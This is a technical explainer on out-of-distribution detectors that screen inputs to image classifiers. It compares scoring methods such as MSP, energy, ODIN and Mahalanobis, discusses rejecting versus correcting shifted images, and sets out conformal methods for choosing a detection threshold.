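# Out-of-distribution detectors as input filters for image classifiers: rejecting images or correcting them

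## What an input filter does and which images it has to handle

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. Its developers train it on labelled examples, and the accuracy they report holds for new images from the same source as those examples. In use, the classifier also receives other images, such as a photograph taken in poor light, a drawing, or a picture of something that is not on the list. Researchers call such images out-of-distribution (OOD) because they come from a different probability distribution than the training data. An input filter is a component in front of the classifier that scores how different each incoming image looks from the training data and flags images whose score is too high. The system can then reject a flagged image by withholding the classifier's answer, or correct it by changing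 it to resemble the training data before classifying it.

CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs used in many experiments in this field, has ten classes: airplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Suppose a classifier with these classes receives three difficult images. The first shows a deer at dusk, the second shows a kangaroo in daylight, and the third is a daylight photograph of a deer whose pixels somebody has altered slightly to make the classifier err.

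### Why the classifier answers every image

The last layer of the network computes one number per class, the logit. A function called the softmax then turns the ten logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ into ten positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{z_j}}$$

The system reports the class with the largest $p_k$ and usually treats that value as its confidence. The formula has no outcome for images outside the ten classes. A picture of a kangaroo produces ten logits just as a picture of a deer does, and the system reports the label with the largest one. *COMBOOD* (2026), which proposes a detector, starts from the observation that a trained classifier outputs a decision for every test image, so a warning that the image is foreign has to come from an additional score.

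The exponential in the softmax also turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. If one logit is 2 higher than nine other equal logits, its class gets 45% of the probability. A difference of 4 gives 86%, and a difference of 6 gives 98%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) points to this mechanism and reports that a handwritten-digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

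High confidence far from the training data also has a geometric cause. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) analyzes networks whose units output the larger of zero and their input (ReLU units). Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input multiplied by an ever larger factor eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others increases without limit, so the confidence tends to 100%. The paper's theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum. But when Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, then brought the pixel values back into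 the allowed range, the network was still more than 95% confident in 99.9% of trials.

Confidence is less extreme on real photographs. The same CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.949 on clean test images, of which it misclassified 8.87%. Its average confidence was 0.764 on CIFAR-100, a companion collection with a hundred other classes, such as kangaroo, and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers. Confidence therefore fell on average for foreign images but stayed fairly high, even though every label the network could choose was wrong. *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) gives a milder example, using five networks from ImageNet, a photograph collection that in its usual form has a thousand classes. The networks gave unfamiliar pictures mostly arbitrary labels, such as "balance beam", "pacifier" and "dust cover", with probabilities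 between 3% and 52%.

Better classifiers do not remove the problem and may make it worse. *ADS-C* (2026) reports that, for a typical test image, a CIFAR-100 classifier assigned only about 0.006 of the probability to classes other than the top one, and a classifier with 200 classes assigned about 0.0004. It attributes this to model quality, since stronger models are more confident regardless of the number of classes. These figures are for clean images, so they do not show how confident the same models are on images outside their classes. They do show that an operator can learn very little from a confidence of 90% taken at face value. According to Shin and Kim (2026) in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, deployed systems accept confident predictions automatically, so confident errors go unnoticed.

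Shafaei and colleagues object to the obvious fix, adding an eleventh class for "none of these", because developers would have to define the class, collect examples of everything it contains, and build a much larger model to cover that variety. One of their experiments supports this objection. A network that learned to separate clean images from one set of foreign images did so almost perfectly, but its accuracy averaged only 68% on another set that was not used in training, where guessing gives 50%.

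### One image through the pipeline

A filter leaves the class list alone. Write $f$ for the classifier, $s$ for the detector (the function that computes the OOD score), $t$ for the threshold, and $g$ for the translator, the model that changes an image in order to correct it. For an image $x$, the system does the following:

- if $s(x) \le t$, it outputs $f(x)$;
- if $s(x) > t$, it either outputs no class (reject) or outputs $f(g(x))$ (correct).

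In an invented example, scores run from 0 to 1 and the operator sets $t = 0.60$. An ordinary image of a deer in daylight scores 0.22, so it passes the filter and the classifier labels it "deer". The image of the deer at dusk scores 0.74. Without the filter, the system would have reported "horse" with 81% confidence, but the filter withholds that answer. If the operator has chosen rejection, the system sends the image to a person or a fallback system, or has the camera take another. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) recommends taking a new measurement or asking a human expert, and for cars, prompting the driver to take over. If the operator has chosen correction, the translator brightens the scene and restores its colours, and the classifier runs on the new image. The output may then be "deer", but the translator may also blur away the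 antlers, in which case the classifier outputs "horse" again and the wrong answer now looks as if it has been checked.

When the filter judges an image clean, the classifier receives the original and makes the same prediction it would have made without the filter, as *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) points out for detection in general. The filter therefore harms clean images only when it flags them by mistake.

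The detector need not share anything with the classifier. Shafaei and colleagues define the reject decision as a separate function, which depends on where the image came from and ignores whether the classifier would get it right. The filter therefore accepts a clean photograph of a deer that the classifier mistakes for a horse, because the image isn't foreign. Finding such errors is a different task, called failure prediction, and Shin and Kim note that detectors designed for foreign images consistently do worse at it than the classifier's top probability. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) therefore apply one threshold to a score for whether the image is foreign, then another to a score for whether the label can be trusted.

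### The dusk deer, the kangaroo and the altered deer

A clean image comes from the same distribution as the training data. Any other image is a shifted image, and what the system can usefully do with it depends on the kind of shift.

The dusk deer is a case of covariate shift because the image looks different but still shows a class on the list. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a change in the distribution of images, $P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x)$, while the relation between image and label, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. The paper's example is a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The dusk deer has a correct label, so correcting the image may recover it. Rejecting the image is also safe, but it loses an answer the system could have had.

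The kangaroo is a case of semantic shift because its class is missing from the list. Tamang and colleagues describe this shift as a change in $P(y \mid x)$. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines it by the labels: those of the foreign images must not overlap with those of the training data. The kangaroo meets both definitions. No output of this classifier can be right, so the useful response is to reject the image rather than correct it. A translator that makes the kangaroo resemble the training data produces something closer to a deer or a dog, and the classifier will label it accordingly.

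How strange an image looks is a poor guide to whether it shows an unfamiliar class or a familiar class in unfamiliar conditions. A kangaroo on grass in good light shares its colours, background and much of its outline with the training photographs of deer, while a deer photographed at dusk may differ from them in nearly every pixel. Tamang and colleagues make the same observation about a fox given to a classifier for cats and dogs. The filter also produces only one score per image. A score of 0.74 does not show whether the light or the animal caused it, so the operator usually has to choose between rejecting and correcting for both cases at once.

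Whether the filter should flag the dusk deer is disputed. Yang and colleagues call detecting covariate shift controversial, because people expect a good classifier to cope with bad light by itself, and a filter that flags every dark photograph discards answers that may be correct. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical images, where a model should answer only for images just like its training data. I think the decision should depend on the classifier's accuracy on the shifted images. If it still recognises most deer at dusk, flagging them discards more correct answers than wrong ones.

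The altered deer is an adversarial image. Yang and colleagues class such images as covariate shift, since the picture still shows a deer. Shafaei and colleagues treat them separately because an adversarial image exploits weaknesses of a particular family of models, whereas a foreign image is foreign whichever model receives it. Measurements by Hein and colleagues support separate treatment. When they altered CIFAR-10 test images, moving each pixel value by at most a tenth of its range, the ordinary network's average confidence rose to 1.000. A randomly chosen altered image got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen clean one about 97 times in 100. A filter that rejects images with low confidence would therefore tend to reject clean images before altered ones.

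If another detector flags the altered deer, both rejection and correction can help. A person will recognise the animal, and correction may remove the alteration, since the image has a right answer. *Rethinking Machine Learning Robustness via its Link with the Out-of-Distribution Problem* (Amich and Eshete, 2022) proposes a single method against both deliberate and natural shifts. However, natural shifts such as dusk do not change in response to the defence, while an attacker with access to the filter can search for an alteration that fools the classifier and keeps the OOD score low. A result on natural shifts is therefore no evidence of safety against attack.

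### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Two rates describe how a filter behaves at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of shifted images that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Suppose a test with 1,000 clean and 200 shifted images comes out like this:

| | Clean images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flags | 50 | 150 |
| Filter passes | 950 | 50 |
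| Total | 1,000 | 200 |

The false-alarm rate is 50/1,000, or 5%, and the detection rate is 150/200, or 75%. Each rate uses only one column, so neither changes if the tester adds more images of the other kind. But the detection rate depends on which shifted images are in the test. If half of the 200 are deer at dusk and half are kangaroos, the filter could reach 75% by flagging 95% of the deer but only 55% of the kangaroos, which are the images that have no right answer.

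In medicine, a positive test means that something is wrong, but much of the OOD literature uses "positive" in the opposite sense. Yang and colleagues describe the convention of counting normal images as positive, and Hendrycks and Gimpel follow it in one of the two versions of their results. Under that convention, a "95% true-positive rate" means that the filter accepts 95% of clean images, which is a false-alarm rate of 5% in the sense used here. The "false-positive rate" is the share of shifted images that the filter accepts, which is 25% in the table.

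The direction of the score also often differs between papers. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022), a high score means a clean image, so the system rejects an image when its score is at or below the threshold. Multiplying all scores by −1 converts one form into the other without changing which images rank as cleaner. Li and colleagues avoid this confusion by counting true and false "accepts" and "rejects", though they count an accept as true only if the classifier also gives the right label.

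### Changing the image or changing the model

Correction changes the image but not the classifier's weights, the numbers set in training. Two other remedies for shifted images change the weights. Developers can retrain the classifier before deployment to make it more robust. Hein and colleagues did this with noise images, which lowered the average confidence on such noise from 0.825 to 0.100 but left it at 0.764 on CIFAR-100. Alternatively, test-time adaptation can keep updating the weights during use, based on the unlabelled images that arrive.

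*Back to the Source* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares these approaches in use. Retraining requires some idea of the shift in advance. Updating the classifier during use does not, but it makes the answer for one image depend on the images around it, and it can go wrong when those images are few, come in a fixed order (such as all the dusk photographs together) or mix several kinds of corruption. A method that changes only the image keeps the classifier frozen and treats each image independently. *Turn Down the Noise* (Raman, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) adds that weight updates can compound their own errors, while a method that changes the input has to start from scratch with every image and handles some shifts badly.

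## Choosing a detector and its place in the pipeline

A detector scores an image using numbers that a model computes from it. A stand-alone detector has its own model, which runs before the classifier. A post-hoc detector uses numbers that the trained classifier already produces, either its logits or the outputs of an earlier layer, called features. The classifier must therefore process every image before the filter can decide whether to withhold the answer.

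### Running the detector before or after the classifier

Computing cost usually favours the post-hoc detector. Let $c_f$ be the classifier's time per image, $c_d$ the time of a stand-alone detector, $c_h$ the extra time of a post-hoc score, and $r$ the share of images that the filter flags. If the system rejects flagged images, the average time per image is

- $c_d + (1-r)\,c_f$ with a stand-alone detector, because the classifier skips the flagged images;
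- $c_f + c_h$ with a post-hoc detector.

Suppose the classifier and the stand-alone detector each take 10 milliseconds, the post-hoc score takes 0.5, and the filter flags 5% of images. If flagged images are rejected, the stand-alone system averages 19.5 milliseconds per image and the post-hoc system 10.5. The stand-alone system would be faster only if its detector took less than 1 millisecond. Correcting flagged images instead adds one classifier run for each of them in both systems. The stand-alone system classifies only the corrected version, while the post-hoc system classifies both the original and the corrected version. The averages rise to 20 and 11 milliseconds, plus the translator's time, which is the same for both.

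Some post-hoc scores take much longer than half a millisecond. *COMBOOD* reports an average inference time of 5.4 milliseconds per image with a 50-layer network on a data-centre graphics card, even though the two parts of its detector run in parallel. The paper also cites a comparison in which every detector developed without foreign training images more than doubled the running time.

A stand-alone detector makes it easier to replace the classifier. It models the clean images, so the operator can keep it and its threshold as long as those images and the class list stay the same. A post-hoc detector stores means, covariances or feature vectors computed from the old network, so the operator has to recompute them and set the threshold again, even if the new network has the same classes and is more accurate.

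A post-hoc detector also misses whatever the classifier's features leave out. Training rewards the network for telling its classes apart, so the features may leave out details that don't help with that task. If a kangaroo and a deer produce nearly the same features, no formula applied to those features can separate them. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) shows the difficulty on a classifier trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In a two-dimensional map of the classifier's last features, the clean images formed ten small clusters, and images from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, formed one large cluster. Clean and foreign images became much harder to separate when photographs of scenes were added as a second foreign dataset.

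A stand-alone detector also fails on some images, but not necessarily the same ones as the classifier. Its drawback is that it cannot account for which unusual images the classifier gets right.

### Scores from the logits

The simplest post-hoc score uses the top softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline, and the literature calls it maximum softmax probability (MSP). With high scores for foreign images, the formula is

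$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k.$$

The intuition is that a clean image usually resembles one class much more than the others, while a foreign image spreads its probability more evenly. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, explain why this often fails. A classifier estimates the probability of a class on the assumption that the image is clean. If $d_{\text{in}}$ stands for "the image is clean", the classifier's output is the ratio

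$$p(y \mid d_{\text{in}}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}{p(d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}.$$

For a photograph of a kangaroo, the probability that the image is clean and shows a deer might be 0.09, and the probability that it is clean might be 0.10. The classifier's softmax output for "deer" is then the ratio of the two, 0.90. Either probability would have been enough to detect the problem, but the softmax output doesn't include them.

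Energy, another post-hoc score, keeps some information that the softmax removes. It is the negative logarithm of the sum in the softmax's denominator:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Three images in a three-class problem illustrate the difference:

| Logits | Top softmax probability | Log-sum-exp | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 0.976 | 5.02 | −5.02 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.665 | 2.41 | −2.41 |
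| (10, 6, 5) | 0.976 | 10.02 | −10.02 |

Adding 5 to each logit in (5, 1, 0) gives (10, 6, 5). This multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax both by $e^5$, so the probabilities stay the same, but the energy score falls by 5. A filter with an energy threshold of −7 would pass the image with logits (10, 6, 5) and flag the other two. A filter using MSP treats (5, 1, 0) and (10, 6, 5) the same at any threshold.

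Energy is useful only if clean images produce larger logits than foreign ones. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not enforce this difference. The difference is a by-product of training, and training the same network differently can weaken it. For confident predictions, the log-sum-exp is very close to the top logit (5.02 against 5 in the example), so energy and the maximum logit often rank images similarly.

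### ODIN's input perturbation

ODIN, the method proposed in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, was an influential attempt to improve MSP without retraining the classifier. It first divides every logit by a temperature $T$, often 1,000:

$$S(x;T) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At such a high temperature, all probabilities are nearly equal, and their small differences depend on how far the top logit is above the average logit. That gap is 3 for both (5, 1, 0) and (10, 6, 5), so temperature alone cannot separate them either.

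ODIN then changes the image slightly before scoring it:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big).$$

For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction that raises the top probability, and $\varepsilon$ sets the step size. An attacker would use the same calculation to lower the probability of the right class. ODIN uses it to raise the probability of whichever class is already most probable. This works as a detector because the scores of clean images tend to rise more than those of out-of-distribution images.

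On a CIFAR-10 classifier with the DenseNet architecture, ODIN reduced the share of TinyImageNet images that passed the filter from 34.7% to 4.3%, with a threshold that accepted 95% of clean images. On a Wide ResNet, this share (called FPR95) fell only from 38.9% to 23.4%.

These results depended on tuning with foreign images. The researchers held out 1,000 images from each foreign dataset, tried ten temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$, and kept the best combination for that dataset. They argue that the choice of tuning images appears unimportant. Hsu and colleagues doubt this, since settings tuned on one kind of foreign image may not suit another. They fix $T$ at 1,000 and choose the $\varepsilon$, from six values, that most raises the scores of clean validation images. They also redesign the classifier's last layer so that each logit is a quotient, $h_k(x)/g(x)$, hoping the two parts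 will behave like the numerator and denominator in their probability formula. The new layer requires retraining the classifier, whereas ODIN's main convenience is that it works without retraining.

ODIN is now mostly of historical interest. Its perturbation requires two forward passes and one backward pass through the classifier, which Abdelzad and colleagues consider a problem for real-time systems. Later detectors are also often better. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a random foreign image gets a higher OOD score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. For a CIFAR-10 classifier and foreign images similar to CIFAR-10, *COMBOOD* lists an average AUROC of 77.51% for ODIN and 90.64% for a detector that compares features with their nearest neighbours.

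### Distances between features

A feature vector $h(x)$ contains more information than the logits, which the last layer computes from it. Distance-based detectors store a description of the clean feature vectors and measure how far a new one lies from them. The Mahalanobis score uses the mean $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together:

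$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c).$$

The inverse of $\Sigma$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean images vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, and the nearest class mean is (0, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their scores are $4/4 = 1$ and $4/0.25 = 16$.

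The formula assumes that each class has a roughly normal distribution, and Abdelzad and colleagues object that nothing guarantees this. They also criticise the original method, which adds up distances from several layers and fits the layer weights separately for each foreign dataset. Hsu and colleagues give all layers the same weight when they have no foreign images.

Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. The detector scales each feature vector to length one, $\hat{h} = h/\lVert h \rVert$, and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest of the stored training vectors:

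$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert \hat{h}(x) - \hat{h}_{(k)} \rVert.$$

A clean image should have many training images nearby, even if its class forms several separate groups. But the detector has to store and search the features of every training image. At four bytes per number, 50,000 images with 512 features each take up about 100 megabytes. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images take up about 10.5 gigabytes with the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network.

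The choice of features can matter as much as the choice of distance. *COMBOOD* records only two numbers for each activation layer of the classifier, the largest and smallest values entering it. It also adds a constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which moves the Mahalanobis distance towards Euclidean distance. On foreign images similar to CIFAR-10, this version reached an average AUROC of 84.77%, against 58.57% for the standard Mahalanobis detector.

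The full COMBOOD detector combines this score with a nearest-neighbour score. In a test on 500 document images, it misjudged 39, while nearest neighbours alone misjudged 79. But for a CIFAR-100 classifier and foreign images similar to its training images, nearest neighbours alone had the higher average AUROC, at 80.18% against 78.76%.

Abdelzad and colleagues take features from an early layer, because the last layers specialise in separating the classes. They average each channel of the layer over the image and train a one-class support vector machine on the clean images. This model learns a boundary around examples of a single kind and takes a few minutes to train. They choose the layer by measuring detection errors on a foreign dataset. The best layer of their CIFAR-10 network was the same for all four foreign datasets they tried, so the choice does not seem to depend heavily on the tuning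 images. It did change with the classifier and its training data, so the search must be repeated when the classifier is replaced. An early-layer detector could in principle stop a flagged image before the rest of the classifier runs, which would recover part of the time that a stand-alone detector saves when flagged images are rejected.

### Detectors with their own model

The most direct stand-alone design is to train a model to estimate the probability density of clean images, $p(x)$, from their pixels and flag images with low density, but this has worked poorly in practice. Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2019 that density models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Abdelzad and colleagues cite this result and add that generative models are hard to train reliably on large, varied images.

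An out-of-distribution image can have a higher density than any typical clean image. Suppose that clean CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each (32 × 32 pixels with three colours), were random noise, with each value drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-density of an image would then be a constant minus half the sum of its squared values. That sum is about 3,072 for a typical clean image and 0 for a uniform grey image whose values are all 0. The grey image therefore has the highest possible density, with a log-density about 1,536 above that of a typical clean image, yet it looks nothing like the noise. Real photographs are not independent noise, but smooth images with little contrast can get high densities for a similar reason, and a filter that rejects low-density images will let them through.

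SSD, a later stand-alone detector, measures distance between learned features and does not estimate a density of pixels. Its developers first train an encoder $\phi$ on unlabelled clean images by self-supervised learning. The encoder receives two altered copies of each photograph, for example with different crops and colours, and learns to give them similar features while keeping those of other photographs apart. An algorithm called k-means then groups the training features into $m$ clusters around their means. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the closest cluster:

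$$s_{\text{SSD}}(x) = \min_{j \le m}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_j)^{\top}\Sigma_j^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_j).$$

Because the encoder has to recognise individual photographs, it may keep details that a ten-class classifier would discard. The detector uses the clusters in place of classes, so it needs no labels. The choice of alterations also affects which shifts it can detect. If the altered copies differ in brightness, training encourages the encoder to ignore brightness, so the detector may respond less to a photograph taken at dusk.

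A stand-alone detector can also use a vision-language model such as CLIP, which maps images and short texts into the same feature space. The detector compares the image with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a deer", and flags the image if even the best match is poor. In principle this suits semantic shift, since a deer at dusk should still match "deer" better than a kangaroo does. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) used CLIP to measure how far whole datasets lie from the training data. Results were largely consistent across three versions of CLIP when the measure compared images with images, but unstable when it used class phrases. They did not test CLIP as a filter for single images, but their results are a reason to check the detector again after changing the CLIP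 version.

### How classifier training changes a post-hoc detector

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested the common assumption that a more accurate classifier also makes post-hoc detection better. They compared 56 networks that shared the ResNet-50 architecture and ImageNet training images but differed in training method. Some networks learned from adversarial images, some from unusual alterations of the training images, some from self-supervised features, and some through modern recipes that combine many techniques for raising accuracy. The researchers ran 21 post-hoc detectors on every network, using eight foreign datasets that ranged from classes close to ImageNet's to handwritten digits and artificial images that imitate sensor failures. None of the datasets shows familiar classes in poor light, so the results apply more to images like the kangaroo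 than to images like the dusk deer.

Among networks no more accurate than the original ResNet-50 (76.19%), detection improved with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38 (1 would mean identical rankings). Most of these networks were adversarially trained. Above 76.19% the correlation was −0.082, so weak that accuracy barely predicted detection, although the researchers describe a rise followed by a fall. Over all networks the correlation was 0.04. Two networks with modern training recipes had accuracies of 80.14% and 80.15%, but their AUROCs, averaged over all detectors and datasets, were 84.65% and 75.69%. The most accurate network, at 80.92%, averaged only 74.33%. Calibration, the agreement between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, was also a poor predictor of detection.

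The researchers traced some of the losses to particular training techniques. MixUp blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels accordingly. The TorchVision 2 recipe uses both, along with other techniques. The table gives the FPR95 of two detectors in an analysis with iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. The ReAct detector limits unusually large feature values before computing its score.

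| Training method | Clean accuracy | FPR95, maximum logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.19% | 30.62% | 16.75% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 57.70% | 40.46% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 77.52% | 88.55% |

Accuracy rises from each row to the next, but both detectors let more foreign images through. With these techniques, the features become smaller and less varied, and more of them are close to zero. The top logits of clean images also span a narrower range, which overlaps more with the range for foreign images. ReAct loses the most because it depends on a pattern of large feature values that the original training produces and that disappears with these techniques. If an operator replaced the original network with the TorchVision 2 version, accuracy would rise by almost five points, but ReAct would stop only about one in nine of these foreign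 images instead of about five in six.

In a statistical breakdown of all the results, the kind of foreign image explained 34.22% of the variation in AUROC, and the particular pairing of network and detector explained 21.05%. The choice of network on its own explained 9.69%, and the choice of detector 7.08%. A ranking of detectors on one network is therefore weak evidence about their order on another.

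The study also shows that some detectors depend strongly on the classifier being right. MSP separated foreign images from correctly classified clean images with an AUROC of 90.72%, but from misclassified ones with only 67.70%. The AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance fell less, from 89.13% to 83.96%, and that of GRAM, which compares feature statistics in many layers, stayed at about 89.7%. MSP tends to flag images that the classifier gets wrong, which some operators may welcome, but this mixes out-of-distribution detection with failure prediction.

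SCALE, which rescales the features before computing an energy score, had the best average rank across the networks, 5.15 out of 21. GRAM came second with 6.54, and its results varied less from network to network. The study tuned the detectors' settings with foreign validation images, which many operators will not have, but GRAM has no settings to tune. For classifiers with standard training, Krumpl and colleagues consider the top detectors from established benchmarks reliable. For networks with heavier training recipes, they recommend detectors that use distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours and GRAM. A smaller test on four vision transformers, a newer type of network, gave similar results. The transformers were more accurate than the ResNets but did not make detection better, and distance-based detectors performed best on them.

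### Predicting which detector suits a classifier

If the best detector depends on the classifier, operators need a way to choose one without examples of every possible foreign image. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier study the classifier's features to guide this choice. They compared detectors on convolutional networks and vision transformers, using four training datasets and three training methods that teach the classifier to estimate its own reliability. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best for foreign images close to the training data, and detectors using the geometry of the features became more competitive as the distance grew. On transformers, the leading detectors were mainly those that measure the error in reconstructing an image's features from a few principal directions of the clean data.

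The researchers relate these differences to neural collapse, a pattern in which the features of each class contract around their mean and the class means spread out evenly. They used eight measures of collapse, computed from the training data, to predict a shortlist of suitable detectors. A predictor trained on one convolutional architecture, VGG-13, made shortlists for another, ResNet-18, without any foreign images for the new network. The gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best detector overall was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector used everywhere. This comparison favours the shortlist because it counts only the best detector on it, which the operator would still have to identify. The method can reduce the number of candidates, but it does not replace testing on images from the intended use.

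Training a classifier to make detection easier may reduce its accuracy under covariate shift. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite work by Harun and colleagues, who controlled the degree of collapse during training and found that stronger collapse helped detection but hurt generalization to other distributions. One plausible explanation is that tight clusters leave more empty space for foreign images but discard variation within a class that could help the network recognise an unusual-looking deer. Generalization to other distributions can mean more than recognising known classes in poor light, so the result does not show how much accuracy on dusk photographs would suffer. Developers can avoid the conflict with a stand-alone detector, training the classifier to recognise deer at dusk and the detector to find foreign images, but the system then has to run two models.

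## Setting the threshold and counting the cost on clean images

A detector ranks images by how out-of-distribution they look, but the operator must choose the score at which the filter starts flagging them. Clean images are available for setting this threshold, while the shifted images that will arrive are not known in advance. The usual method is therefore to fix the share of clean images that the filter may flag by mistake and accept the resulting detection rate.

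### From clean scores to a threshold

The operator first sets aside clean images that were not used to train the classifier or the detector, or to choose their settings. A threshold set on training images would be too low, because models fit the images they have learned from. New clean images would score higher, and the filter would flag far more of them than intended. The effect is extreme with a nearest-neighbour detector, since every stored training image is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero.

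Suppose the operator has 1,000 such calibration images and tolerates a false-alarm rate of 5%. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the detector on the 1,000 images and sort the scores.
2. Take the 50th-highest score as the threshold, so that the filter flags a new image only if it scores higher.
3. Run the filter with this threshold on a second set of clean images and count the flags.

If the second set also has 1,000 images, the operator should expect the detector to flag about 50 of them. The count has a standard deviation of about 10 because chance affects both sets. A count of 62 is therefore unremarkable, but 85 suggests that the two sets differ or that some calibration images were also training images. The check is most informative when the second set comes from a later day than the first, because the images in use will also come from later days.

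### What the finite-sample guarantee covers

Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that turn scores into error guarantees, explains why the 50th-highest score is the right choice. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare each new image $x$ with the calibration images $x_1, \dots, x_n$. With high scores for foreign images, their formula is

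$$u(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

The quantity $u(x)$ is called a p-value, and a small one means that few calibration images look as foreign as the new image. The filter flags the image if $u(x) \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated false-alarm rate. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the filter flags the new image when at most 49 calibration images score at least as high, which means its score is above the 50th-highest calibration score.

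If a new clean image comes from the same source as the 1,000 calibration images, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The filter flags it if it lands in the top 50, so the probability of a false alarm is 50/1,001, or just under 5%. This guarantee holds for any detector, even one that returns random numbers, although that detector would catch only about 5% of the images it is meant to flag.

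The argument requires the images to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent images from one source meet this condition, but it fails if the calibration photographs were taken in summer and the new ones in winter. The number of calibration images, $n$, also limits how low the tolerated rate can go. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, as *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026) notes, so a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration images.

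The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have collected. A set that happens to contain few unusual images gives a threshold that is too low, and the filter keeps that threshold for every later image. Bates and colleagues describe how much the true false-alarm rate $a$ varies from one calibration set to another:

$$a \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor.$$

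For 1,000 images and a target of 5%, this distribution puts the true rate between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets. The relative spread shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, so lower targets need more images. With 1,600 images, a true rate above 12% is very unlikely when the target is 10%, but Bates and colleagues consider a rate above 1.5% quite possible when the target is 1%.

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, measured this variation on photographs of house numbers. They formed 53 calibration sets of 10,000 clean images, applied a target of 10% to each, and measured the true rate on more than 520,000 other clean images. The 53 rates varied around 10% much as the formula predicts.

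An operator who wants a guarantee on more than the average false-alarm rate can choose a more cautious threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to search for a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate within a target with a chosen probability, for example at most 5% with 90% probability. With 1,000 calibration images, the Beta distribution gives the 41st-highest score as the threshold instead of the 50th. The average false-alarm rate falls to 4.1%, and at most one calibration set in ten leads to a true rate above 5%. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) requires a minimum calibration set size for this kind of guarantee. In this example the minimum is 45 images, because with fewer, even the highest calibration score doesn't keep the rate within 5% with 90% probability.

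This correction holds for one target chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues also give corrections that hold for all thresholds at once, but these are more conservative. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% chance of failure, one of them raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. Novello and colleagues applied such a correction, with a 1% chance of failure, to the results of 18 detectors on a standard benchmark. Most AUROCs fell by one to two points, while the best detectors often lead by only a fraction of a point.

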